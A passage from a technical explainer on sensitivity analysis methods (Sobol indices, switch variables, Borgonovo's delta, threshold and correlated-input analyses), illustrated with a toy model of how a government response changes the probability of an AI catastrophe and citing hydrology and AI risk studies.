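Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, measured how many runs a substitute saves on a ten-input model of how materials resist deformation. A substitute fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same first-order and total indices as two million runs of the model itself. Direct estimates from about 1,000 runs were either unreliable or very uncertain, and the substitute remained the most accurate method until tens of thousands of runs were available. One input explained about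 70% of the variance, which probably made this model easier to approximate than one in which many inputs interact.

Francom and Nachtsheim suggest 10 to 100 runs per input for a Gaussian process, a common type of substitute. With 20 inputs, that means 200 to 2,000 runs. The low end is about as many runs as a Morris screening takes, and the substitute provides far more information if it is accurate. Screening first is safer when the analyst can do only 200 runs and doubts that they are enough for an accurate substitute.

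In the example model's long window, a regression on the three inputs and their pairwise products would recover R exactly from seven runs, one for each coefficient. In the short window, R has a sharp edge that no such regression can reproduce. The table gives the best possible fit with and without the product of the trigger and the lag.

| Short window | Original model | Regression without trigger × lag | Regression with trigger × lag |
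|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance of R reproduced | 100% | 78% | 90% |
| First-order index of strength | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| First-order index of trigger | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Interaction of trigger and lag | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| R at s = 1, t = l = 30 | 0 | −10 | −5.5 |

The regression with the extra product term gives nearly correct indices, but it also implies that a very late response adds 5.5 months of hazard. It could be used to rank the inputs but not to predict the outcome of a particular response. The regression without the term reproduces most of the variance but misses the interaction that dominates the short window. An analyst who chose the terms before looking for interactions could not tell from the indices alone that an interaction was missing.

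Analysts who have already run a Monte Carlo simulation can often avoid new runs by sorting the existing draws into bands, as described earlier for the long window, and estimating first-order indices from them. Small samples inflate these estimates. With ten bands, an input with no effect will appear to explain 9% of the variance on average in a sample of 100 draws, and 0.9% in a sample of 1,000. Analysts should therefore compare each index with that of a dummy input.

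Banding also gives no total indices. An analyst can estimate them by fitting a substitute model to the same draws and running it as many times as the indices require. This could work for expert-based AI risk models that already come with a Monte Carlo sample, even if the original program is no longer available.

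## The form of the response as an uncertain input

All the indices calculated so far assume that the response takes effect at full strength from its first day, although a real one might build up gradually. An analyst who makes this assumption will find an index of zero for the form of the response, as for any input held constant.

The form of the response is harder to vary than its trigger, lag or strength because it isn't a number. Sometimes an analyst can turn it into one. A step is a ramp with zero build-up time, for example, so build-up time could be an ordinary input. But no single scale also covers a ban that expires, a law with staged dates and a response that grows with each new accident. If an analyst numbered these shapes 1, 2 and 3, the order would be arbitrary, and methods that use the size of a change would give results that depend on the numbering. These include tornado diagrams,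 which need a low and a high value for each input, and elementary effects, which divide by the size of the change in the input.

Sobol indices work even when an input's values are labels instead of numbers. The first-order index measures how much the average output varies across an input's values, so only the output has to be a number.

### The switch variable

To include the form of the response, the analyst adds a switch variable, an extra input that selects the form used in each run. The analyst assigns each form a probability, then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each run to choose among them. If a step and a ramp are equally likely, numbers below 0.5 select the step and higher numbers select the ramp. The rest of the Sobol analysis stays the same.

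The method was first used for inputs that are whole maps. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) describes how Tarantola and colleagues used it to test whether errors that vary from place to place mattered in their model. They drew a random number. If it was below 0.5, they fixed the error map at a nominal value, such as its mean; otherwise they simulated a random map. They analysed two such switches alongside six ordinary inputs, found small sensitivity indices for the switches, and concluded that they didn't need to model the errors more accurately. In this literature, the switch is called a "trigger" parameter, which is unrelated to the trigger of a response.

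Baroni and Tarantola (2012), in *A general probabilistic framework for uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of deterministic models*, extended the idea to every source of uncertainty, including the structure of the model. Switches can also help an analyst decide which inputs a model needs, which is a different question from choosing between rival formulas for a response. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) gives each input an on/off variable and measures how much of the variation in a fitted model's prediction error comes from including or excluding that input.

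### A step or a ramp in the long window

Suppose that the response in the long window is equally likely to be a step or a ramp. The ramp starts from nothing when the response takes effect and grows evenly until it reaches the full strength s just as the window closes. Its average strength over that period is s/2, so it removes half as many months of hazard as a step would:

R = F × s × (60 − t − l), where F is 1 for a step and ½ for a ramp.

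In the first of the four Monte Carlo draws shown earlier, the trigger was in month 6, the lag was 9 months and the strength was 0.8. With these values, a step response removes 36 months of hazard and leaves a 21% chance of catastrophe, while a ramp removes 18 months and leaves a 34% chance.

R averages 15 months for a step and 7.5 for a ramp, so the overall mean is 11.25 and each form's mean differs from it by 3.75. The variance due to the form alone is therefore 3.75² = 14.06. With the form known, the remaining variance is 125 for a step and a quarter of that, 31.25, for a ramp, which averages 78.13. The total variance is 78.13 + 14.06 = 92.19, so the first-order index of the form is 14.06/92.19 = 0.15.

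The total index is calculated from pairs of runs that have the same strength, trigger and lag but independently drawn forms. In half of the pairs the forms differ, and the two results then differ by half of s × (60 − t − l). The mean square of this difference is 350/4 = 87.5. Half the average squared difference over all pairs is therefore ½ × ½ × 87.5 = 21.88, and dividing this by the output variance gives a total index of 0.24.

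| Input | First-order, form fixed as a step | First-order, form uncertain | Total, form fixed as a step | Total, form uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Form | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Trigger | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Lag | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The form of the response ranks above both the trigger and the lag on either index, although the analysis with a fixed step did not show that it mattered. Interactions account for 16% of the variance, up from 10% with the fixed step, because the difference between a step and a ramp is larger when the response is strong and early.

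Adding an uncertain input lowers the variance here from 125 to 92. The possibility of a ramp adds uncertainty, but it also makes the response weaker on average, which shrinks the effect of the other inputs. An analyst who assumed a step would therefore have overstated both the average benefit of a response and the spread. Learning the form would reduce the variance on average, but learning that it is a step would raise it back to 125.

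Because the hazard in the example is constant, the model's output depends only on the number of months removed. A full-strength ban that expires halfway through the remaining time removes as much as the ramp, so adding it to the list would only add weight to F = ½. If the hazard rose during the window, the ramp would remove more than the expiring ban because the ramp is strongest when the hazard is highest. So the rest of the model determines which shapes are worth listing separately.

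### The probabilities of the shapes

An analyst can base the trigger on how quickly governments reacted to past warnings. The probabilities of a step and a ramp are harder to base on evidence because they concern how a government would react to an unprecedented danger. The 50% in the example is a convenient assumption, and the ranking depends on it.

| Probability of a step | First-order index of form | First-order index of strength | First-order index of trigger (and of lag) |
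|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 33% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

The form has a larger first-order index than the trigger only if the probability of a step is between about 12% and 65%. Two analysts who disagreed only about this probability could disagree about whether the form or the trigger deserves more research, but both would rank the strength first.

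Yang, Ye and colleagues, in *Process interactions can change process ranking in a coupled complex system*, studied this problem with a simple aquifer model of groundwater flow between a lake and a river. The flow depends on how rain seeps into the ground (recharge), what the aquifer is made of (geology) and how fast snow melts upstream. Each process had two rival models, which gave eight versions of the whole. With equal weights on the rival models, learning the correct recharge model and its parameters would leave an average variance of 1.77 in the flow, compared with 1.93 for geology, so recharge ranked higher. Yang and colleagues then weighted the two geology models 0.8 and 0.2, which lowered the geology figure to 1.63, and concluded that geology would now rank higher. However, they compared 1.63 with the old recharge figure, which was an average over the two geology models and would also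 change with their weights, so the calculation doesn't establish that the ranks swap.

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) later tested this more thoroughly in *An Efficient Quasi-Monte Carlo Method for Concurrent Estimation*, drawing 2,000 random sets of weights for the same three processes and recalculating the indices for each set. Snowmelt generally had the highest total index, but the order of geology and recharge depended on the weights. With equal weights, geology had a total index of 0.21 and recharge 0.15, but over all 2,000 sets the index of geology tended to be the lowest of the three. They recommend setting the weights from all available information, including expert elicitation. The same test would suit a response function. An analyst who can't defend a probability of 50% for one form of the function can vary it and report which ranks stay the same.

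A shape that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, however likely it is in reality. Suppose a government might also announce a response and never enforce it, so F = 0. Giving this shape a 10% chance, and a step and a ramp 45% each, raises the first-order index of the form from 0.15 to 0.25. If all three shapes are equally likely, the index is 0.42, twice that of the strength, and the form becomes the top-ranked input. A strength near zero could also represent an unenforced law, but a uniform distribution gives a strength below 0.01 only a 1% chance, so an analyst who thinks this kind of failure is likely has to add it somewhere. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their indices cannot detect a process the modeller left out, and the same limitation applies to a missing shape.

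The method also assumes that the choice of one model doesn't affect the choice of another. An overnight ban seems more likely after a frightening accident than after a critical report, so a step would probably coincide with high strength. As with government competence earlier, the analyst could add a common cause, such as the severity of the accident, and let both form and strength depend on it.

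Some parameters exist in only one of the shapes. Suppose the ramp reached full strength after an uncertain share of the remaining time, anywhere from 0 to 1, instead of at the very end. A step has no such build-up share. If the response were certainly a ramp, learning this share alone would remove 4.69 from the variance of R. With a switch that makes a step and a ramp equally likely, the share has no effect in half the runs, which halves its average effect and so quarters the variance to 1.17. Another 1.17 comes from its interaction with the switch. Ranking inputs by first-order index would therefore credit the build-up share with only a quarter of the variance it would have with the ramp alone. The total index is better here because it includes both parts.

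### Separate rankings and grouped inputs

Instead of using a switch, an analyst can run a separate analysis for each shape and compare the rankings. This needs no probabilities for the shapes and shows whether the advice depends on the form. It does in the aquifer model, where snowmelt was the most influential process and recharge the least in one of the eight versions, and the order was reversed in another. A decision-maker who believed one of these versions would not want an average over all eight.

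Separate rankings for the step and the ramp can also agree and still miss the effect of the form. In the long window, the ramp halves R in every run, which divides every part of the variance by four and leaves the shares unchanged. Both analyses would give the strength a share of 0.60 and the two timing inputs 0.15 each, but neither would include the 7.5-month gap between the average results of a step and a ramp.

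Dai and Ye (2015), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis for multiple scenarios and models*, combined the separate analyses into one index for each parameter. They average the variance that a parameter explains across the models, weighted by each model's plausibility, and divide it by the average total variance due to parameters. A parameter counts as zero in any model that lacks it. For the build-up share, this would give a numerator of 2.34, or half of 4.69, with nothing transferred to an interaction. But their index deliberately leaves out the variance between models. For the step and the ramp, it would again give 0.60, 0.15 and 0.15, and nothing for the form. The index can help someone decide which parameters to measure while the choice of model remains open, but it doesn't measure how much that choice matters.

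Another option is to treat the choice of model and its parameters as one group. *A new process sensitivity index to identify important system processes* introduced a first-order index of this kind for hydrology, grouping all the rival models of a process with their uncertain parameters. It measures how much the variance would fall on average if researchers knew both the right model of that process and its exact parameters. Yang and colleagues later added a total index, which also counts interactions with other processes.

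In the example, the response's form and strength determine how much of the remaining hazard it removes, and its trigger and lag determine how much time it has to act.

| Group | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Form and strength | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Trigger and lag | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Learning the form and the strength together would remove 66% of the variance. Their separate indices add up to 61% because they leave out the interaction between the two. Grouping also handles parameters that exist in only one shape. The build-up share would belong to the first group along with the switch, so there would be no need to divide the group's effect between them. However, the group index doesn't show which member of the group to study.

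Groups of inputs, like single inputs, can rank differently by first-order and total index because of interactions. In the aquifer model, recharge had a first-order index of 0.15 and geology 0.07, but their total indices were 0.15 and 0.21. Geology interacts with snowmelt because the flow depends on how easily water moves through the ground multiplied by the difference in water level that drives it. Recharge adds to the flow almost independently of both. Hydrologists choosing one process to study should therefore prefer recharge to geology, but simplifying geology would cause more error.

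Yang and colleagues run every combination of models separately, which takes N × (number of groups + 2) runs for each combination. For eight combinations and three processes, that is 40 × N. A switch for each process would spread a single sample over the combinations and take 5 × N, although the random choice of models would make the estimates noisier for the same N. Either way takes far fewer runs than the direct approach described earlier, also called nested sampling. For the first-order index of recharge, the error fell below 1% after about 320,000 runs, compared with 440 million with nested sampling. For models too slow even for this, *A New Multi-Model Absolute Difference-based Sensitivity (MMADS) Analysis Method* (Yang and Ye, 2022) describes a way to screen out unimportant processes when both the models and their parameters are uncertain.

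### Adding dates to an AI risk model

The step and the ramp are two versions of one small part of a model. A modeller with experience in health economics tested a larger structural change on Carlsmith's estimate, in an essay for an AI risk contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The modeller complained that people who estimate AI risk argue at length about parameter values but rarely about which events a model should contain and how they should connect.

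The modeller kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration and placed them in a race with two other outcomes. One is solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and the other is a catastrophe with a different cause, such as a pandemic, permanent totalitarian rule or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Whichever comes first determines the result, because an AI system cannot destroy a civilization that has already collapsed, and in this model it cannot escape control once alignment is solved.

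The inputs came from the modeller's own 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. On average, respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented, including a 9.7% chance of one caused by AI out of human control. The modeller simulated the race thousands of times with dates drawn from the survey answers but held the probability of every step at its mean, so that only the new structure could change the result. The chance of an out-of-control catastrophe fell from 9.8% in a version without dates to 6.7% with them.

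The difference arises because the survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey elicited it, while its median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment solved a few years too late. But about 20% of the answers put alignment strictly before catastrophe, so a model that samples the whole range has alignment solved in time in some runs. In the example, the short window's mean probability is below its result at central inputs for the same reason.

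The modeller listed several reasons to distrust the exact numbers:

- Some survey questions were ambiguous, and none asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe would happen by 2070, the contest's cut-off date for the invention of AI.
- Part of the fall only moved probability to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so humanity is not safer by the whole difference.
- The model contains no reaction by governments, which might speed up or slow down funding for alignment research. Carlsmith's product doesn't model this either, but the modeller considered it less likely to mislead because it makes no claims about dates.
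- Alignment arrives all at once and removes the risk completely. In the terms of the example model, it is a step with a strength of 1.

The test of one structural assumption depends on another. In an exploratory version of the model, the modeller also counted it as success if people developed a test that could tell whether an AI system was aligned before giving it dangerous tasks, since this might persuade governments to ban unsafe systems. The risk fell substantially further. The modeller put this result in a note, citing a lack of expertise in alignment, and claimed that the model with dates suited a question with a deadline, not that it was better than Carlsmith's in general.

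A reader objected to the modeller calling permanent totalitarian rule an "s-risk", because people who study s-risks usually mean suffering on a vast scale rather than lost opportunities to flourish. The modeller thanked the reader for clearing up the confusion, which affects the category's name but not the 6.7%.

Changing a model's structure can also raise its estimate. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if at least one of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no reason to favour any particular probability for them should put the chance of doom higher than it first appears.

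The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% shows how much the choice of structure changes the estimate, but not how much of the spread it explains. To calculate that share, an analyst would have to give each structure a probability and let the other inputs vary too. If the two structures were equally likely, each estimate would lie 1.55 percentage points from their mean, which gives a variance of 2.4. If the estimates within each structure had a standard deviation of 2 points, the choice of structure would account for about 38% of the total variance. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would account for about 2%. The essay held the probabilities at their means, so it doesn't report a spread within either structure. Structure could therefore be a leading source of uncertainty or a negligible one.

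## How the chosen output and the assumed ranges change the ranking

Even when the model stays the same, the analyst's choice of which output to explain, or of how wide a range to give each input, can reverse the ranking of the trigger, the lag and the strength.

The output so far has been R, the months of hazard that the response removes. Suppose a government wants to know only whether a response would arrive before the short window closes. The output is then 1 if t + l is below 30 months and 0 otherwise. The response's strength doesn't affect when it arrives, so both of its indices are 0. For a given trigger t, the chance of arriving in time is (30 − t)/30. This chance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across all triggers, so its variance is 1/12. The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4, and the trigger's first-order index is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3.

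If the analyst knows the lag but not the trigger, the remaining variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of arriving in time with that lag. This averages 1/6 across lags, so the trigger's total index is 2/3. The lag has the same first-order and total indices as the trigger, and the interaction between the two inputs accounts for the last third of the variance.

### Chance and ignorance

The output can also be whether a catastrophe happens. For each draw of the inputs, the program calculates P, then uses a random number to record a 1 with probability P or a 0 otherwise. In the long window, P averages about 36%, so this output has a variance of about 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23. P has a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0056, so the trigger, the lag and the strength together explain about 2% of the output's variance, and the random number explains the rest. In the short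 window, the three inputs explain about 1%.

Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatory and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the roll of a die as an example of aleatory uncertainty. More data would not help predict the next roll. Someone who suspects the die is loaded also has epistemic uncertainty, which enough rolls would resolve.

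The boundary between chance and what an analyst could learn depends partly on the model, because adding predictors can explain some of what looked like chance. In the example, the random number stands for everything the model leaves out, such as which developer makes a serious mistake in which month.

Society's response matters despite the 2% figure. A full-strength response at the central timing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 45% to 26%, which most people would consider a large benefit. The figure is low because an event with a probability between 26% and 45% is hard to predict in a single case, so even knowing the response exactly would leave most of the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens.

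*Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes two Sobol indices for models with built-in chance, one that keeps the chance in the output and one that averages it out first. In the example, averaging it out gives P, and the three inputs then explain all of the variance. P is usually the better output, because it is the number that risk estimates report and because research can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. The yes-or-no output suits someone who wants to know how well research could ever let us predict the event. An analyst can then calculate a total index for the chance itself, as *Global sensitivity analysis for models described by stochastic differential equations* (2018) notes. In the long window, this index is about 0.98.

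An analyst can calculate P directly if the model has a formula for it, but in a simulation of many interacting developers and governments, the analyst may have to run the model repeatedly at the same inputs and count the catastrophes. In the long window, about 400 repeats at each set of inputs would reduce the variance from chance to a tenth of the variance from the inputs. The earlier Sobol design would then need two million runs instead of 5,000. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) uses substitute models to reduce this computation.

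Without the averaging, total indices can be badly misleading. The usual formula compares pairs of runs that differ in one input, but if each run also uses a new random number, the outputs differ mostly by chance. In the long window, the formula would give about 0.99 for the strength and 0.98 for the trigger. It would also give 0.98 for a dummy input that has no effect on the output, which would expose the error.

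### Skewed and rare outcomes

Frequent small deviations and rare large ones can produce the same variance. Suppose one input raises or lowers an estimated probability by 5 percentage points, with equal chances, and another adds 50 points in one case out of a hundred and nothing otherwise. The first contributes a variance of 5² = 25 and the second 0.01 × 0.99 × 50² = 24.75. The two inputs have nearly equal first-order indices, but a government preparing for the worst case would care far more about the second.

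Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, points out that the variance fully describes a decision-maker's uncertainty only in special cases, such as when the output has a normal distribution. He proposed an index, delta, that uses the whole distribution. The analyst first plots the probability density of the output with every input uncertain, then fixes one input at some value and plots the density again. Half the area between the two curves is the share of probability that has moved. Delta is the average of this share over all values of the input:

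δ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy ]

f(y) is the density of the output, and f(y | x) is its density given the input x. Delta is 0 only if the output does not depend on the input, and for a continuous output, delta for all the inputs together is 1.

In the short window, delta for R is about 0.26 for the trigger, 0.26 for the lag and 0.15 for the strength, the same order as with the Sobol indices. R is exactly zero in half of all cases, so it has no ordinary density, but the more general definition of delta in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) covers such outputs.

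The analyst would get the same deltas from the cumulative hazard H or the probability P, because each of these always rises or always falls as R increases. Francom and Nachtsheim note that taking the logarithm of an output leaves delta unchanged but can substantially change what the Sobol indices mean. Two analysts who report the same risk on different scales could therefore rank the inputs differently by Sobol index but not by delta.

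Ranking inputs by delta can put a different one first than ranking them by their contribution to the variance. In a standard test function with three inputs, Borgonovo estimated a delta of 0.33 for the first input and 0.39 for the second, while their first-order indices were 0.39 and 0.29. The third input had a first-order index of only 0.02 but a delta of 0.28, because learning its value changes the shape of the output's distribution much more than its mean.

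He also compared the measures on a safety model with seven inputs. The sixth input ranked first by delta, and the second ranked first by variance. This result is weaker evidence because the three highest deltas were 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17, and he estimated them by fitting curves to samples of about 1,000 draws, so their order could be due to sampling error. Both measures ranked the same four inputs lowest.

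Delta can still give a low score to an input that matters only in rare disasters. If the two inputs with equal variance are the only uncertain ones, delta is 0.50 for the one that moves the estimate by 5 points and 0.02 for the one that can add 50 points. The second scores low because it changes the output in only one case out of a hundred, and delta measures how much probability moves but not how far.

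### Crossing a threshold

For rare outcomes, an analyst can ask which inputs determine whether the output enters a critical region. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) calls this target sensitivity analysis and distinguishes it from conditional sensitivity analysis, which measures which inputs matter among the cases already inside the region. If the critical region is an increase of more than 20 points, a target analysis attributes all of the sensitivity to the input that can add 50 points and none to the other input.

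A target analysis of the short window uses the yes-or-no output for whether a response arrives in time. For the long window, a government might aim to bring the probability of catastrophe below 26%. This requires R to exceed 30 months, which it does in about 11% of draws.

| Output | Strength, first-order | Strength, total | Trigger (and lag), first-order | Trigger (and lag), total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
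| Long window, R | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Long window, whether P is below 26% | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Short window, R | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Short window, whether the response is in time | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Short window, R when the response is in time | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

In the long window, the strength ranks first for both outputs, but interactions account for 58% of the variance in whether P is below 26%, compared with 10% of the variance in R. Getting P below 26% requires both a strength above 0.5 and a total delay below 30 months, so no single input can ensure it. Learning only the strength would, on average, remove a quarter of the variance in whether P meets this target, compared with 60% of the variance in R.

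The last row is a conditional analysis that excludes late responses. The strength of the response does not affect whether it arrives in time, but it has the highest first-order index in this analysis. The last row is more useful to a legislature that has already passed a law with a firm starting date, and the row above it to one that has not yet reacted to a warning.

Excluding cases also makes the inputs dependent. In the short window, a response with a late trigger can arrive in time only if its lag is short, so the trigger and the lag, which were independent before the exclusion, have a correlation of −0.5 among the remaining draws.

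*Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018) compares three ways to recode a model's output around a region of interest: setting values outside the region to zero, discarding them, or recording only whether each run falls inside. It adopts the third because this shows which inputs matter for reaching the region and does not depend on the values within it.

A hard cut discards information, however. In the long window, a run with P at 26.5% counts the same as one with P at 45%, and only about 114 of 1,000 runs reach the target. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no cut with a score that is 1 inside the critical region and falls smoothly towards 0 with distance from it. The analyst must then choose how fast the score falls, and that choice can also affect the ranking.

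### The assumed ranges

A sensitivity index depends on both how uncertain an input is and how strongly it affects the output. Suppose experts agree that a response in the long window would remove between 40% and 60% of the hazard, so the strength runs from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of from 0 to 1. The variance of the strength falls from 1/12 to 1/300, and the variance of its separate effect on R falls from 75 to 3. The trigger and the lag still contribute 18.75 each, and interactions add 0.5, so the total variance of R is 41.

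| Range of the strength | First-order index of strength | First-order index of trigger (and of lag) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The equation for R is the same in every row, and raising the strength by 0.1 has the same effect as before. Only the experts' confidence has changed. Halving the width of the strength range, while keeping it centred on 0.5, makes the three inputs equally influential. Moving the narrower range up to 0.5 to 1 ranks the timing inputs above strength, because a month of delay has a larger effect when the response is strong.

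The ranges can also determine how much interaction an analyst finds. In Borgonovo's safety model, every input had a lognormal distribution with an error factor (the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) of 2. The first-order indices summed to 94%, so the inputs seemed to act almost separately. When he raised all the error factors to 6, the sum fell to 57%. Experts often disagree by a factor of ten or more about the inputs to AI catastrophe models, so an analyst who uses narrow ranges could wrongly conclude that a one-at-a-time analysis is good enough.

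Narrow ranges can be as hard to defend as wide ones. A range of 0 to 1 for the strength may only mean that nobody has studied the question. The strength then ranks high because of ignorance, which is a good reason to study it. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 may reflect the views of a few experts who have read the same papers. The strength then ranks low because of overconfidence, and researchers who followed the ranking would study other parameters instead.

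### Testing the assumed distributions

An analyst could repeat the analysis for every plausible set of distributions, but this takes many model runs and someone has to choose the sets. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, developed a method that needs no new runs. They calculate how quickly an input's total index would change if probability moved from one part of the input space to another, which identifies the small shift that would change the index most. They then recalculate the indices from the existing runs, giving more weight to runs in regions that gained probability and less to the others.

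Suppose an analyst draws strengths uniformly from 0 to 1, then decides that values between 0.25 and 0.75 are three times as likely as values outside that range. Reweighting gives runs in the middle half a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 0.5. In the long window, this lowers the first-order index of the strength from 0.60 to 0.51 and raises that of the trigger from 0.15 to 0.20, but the ranking stays the same.

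Hart and Gremaud tested the method on the Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain inputs. Two inputs clearly mattered most, but shifting the input distributions could change their importance relative to each other. One input stayed unimportant under every shift, so an analyst could safely fix it at a single value.

That first version shifts the joint distribution of all the inputs, so it can also introduce correlations between them. A second paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), shifts the distribution of each input separately and keeps the inputs independent. Its main example is a model of a pollutant spreading through a moving fluid. The model has nine inputs, each uncertain by 30% in either direction, and the analysis used 10,000 samples. Source strength had the highest total index. It dropped to fifth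 place under the shift that reduced its index most, and was far ahead of every other input under the opposite shift. Three inputs had little influence under any shift.

Hart and Gremaud recommend the joint version when an analyst has assumed independence only for lack of knowledge, and the separate version when there are reasons to believe the inputs are independent. AI catastrophe models usually fit the first case. However, the joint version divides the input space into coarser regions, so it may miss shifts that the separate version finds. In a test with ten inputs whose effects add up, the separate version found larger changes in the indices.

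A ranking that passes the test can still change under different assumed ranges. The method looks for the worst shift close to the assumed distributions and accepts it only if the sampling error stays below a limit, with a suggested value of 1.5 times the original error. Restricting the strength to between 0.4 and 0.6 would discard four-fifths of the draws, which would probably exceed that limit, so the method might miss the reversal in the table above. It also can't test values outside the sampled range, because there are no model runs there. If the true lag could be 60 months, an analyst who had sampled only up to 30 would have to run the model again.

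### When the inputs move together

R depends on the trigger and the lag only through their sum, so its spread depends on whether the two tend to be long together. In the long window, the mean of R is 15 months however they are related, but the variance is 125 + 50ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. The variance would be 75 if an early trigger always came with a long lag, so that the two always added up to 30 months, and 175 if they were always equal. Assuming independence gives 125, which is two-thirds too high in the first case and more than a quarter too low in the second.

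As the earlier example of correlated delays showed, the two Sobol indices are no longer shares of the variance when inputs are correlated. Kucherenko, Tarantola and Annoni published formulas for this case in 2012. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (Kucherenko, Klymenko and Shah, 2016) extends them to models whose inputs must satisfy constraints, such as a response that has to arrive in time. The definitions of the indices stay the same. To estimate the trigger's total index, the analyst still compares two runs that differ only in the trigger, but must now draw both trigger values from the trigger's distribution conditional on the lag. If the trigger always equals the lag, both draws give the same value, so the two runs are identical and the total index is zero.

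| Long window | t + l always 30 | Independent | t and l always equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of R | 75 | 125 | 175 |
| Strength, first-order | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Strength, total | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Trigger (and lag), first-order | 0 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Trigger (and lag), total | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Kucherenko and colleagues explain that the first-order index now includes the effect an input shares with the inputs related to it, while the total index excludes that shared effect. This is why the three first-order indices in the last column sum to 1.29. As in the earlier example, the first-order index still shows which input to learn first. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) makes the same point.

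The total index is harder to use. In another 2018 paper, *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, Hart and Gremaud interpret it as the error that remains when the best possible function of the other inputs replaces the model. When the trigger equals the lag, the function s × (60 − 2l) matches the model exactly, so the trigger's total index is zero. But that does not justify fixing the trigger at month 15 while the lag varies, which would cut the variance from 175 to 100. Dropping both inputs because each has a total index of zero would be worse, since their joint total index is 0.57.

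A group index for the two delays avoids this problem if the strength is independent of both. When inputs are related, Shapley effects still sum to 100% and the definition of Borgonovo's delta does not change. The choice of measure may not always matter. In a four-input test with two correlated pairs, *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) found that both Sobol indices and delta gave the same ranking.

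The column for delays that always add up to 30 months shows the limits of all these measures as a guide to policy. The trigger and the lag have indices of zero because their total never varies. Yet if a new law cut the lag by ten months without affecting the trigger, a response of average strength would remove five more months of hazard. The indices don't reflect this effect because they are calculated with the correlation between trigger and lag held fixed, and the law would break that correlation.

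The strength and speed of a response may also be related. A frightening accident could make a response both strong and fast by silencing opponents and letting governments use emergency powers. Competent governments probably legislate faster and might also enforce their rules better. But the quickest measures are often voluntary promises, while a treaty with inspections would take years to negotiate and might remove much more of the hazard.

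Stronger responses could have shorter or longer lags, and these two possibilities have large and opposite effects on the spread. In an extreme version of the first, the lag falls steadily from 30 months at zero response strength to 0 at full strength, while the trigger stays independent. In an extreme version of the second, the lag rises from 0 to 30 months as strength increases.

| Long window | Mean of R | Variance of R | Mean probability of catastrophe |
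|---|---|---|---|
| Strong responses are fast | 17.5 months | 199 | 34% |
| Strength and lag are independent | 15 months | 125 | 36% |
| Strong responses are slow | 12.5 months | 49 | 38% |

If strong responses are fast, the strong ones get more time to work and the weak ones get less, so the results spread further apart. The lag's first-order index rises from 0.15 to 0.87, because learning the lag also reveals the strength. A historical study of how long laws take to come into force would then look far more valuable than if lag and strength were independent. That value depends on an assumed relationship, so the study should also check whether faster laws were in fact stronger.

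## What sensitivity analyses of AI models have found

Published sensitivity analyses of AI models mostly focus on how fast AI will improve. That speed affects how long a danger window lasts, but it is not enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within the window. A few recent models estimate that probability and include a deliberate slowdown, but they vary the slowdown's features in separate scenarios instead of all together.

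### Whether AI progress could speed itself up

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used Sobol indices to study whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate indefinitely, even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed. Such an acceleration could leave less time to respond to a catastrophe, but it is not itself a catastrophe.

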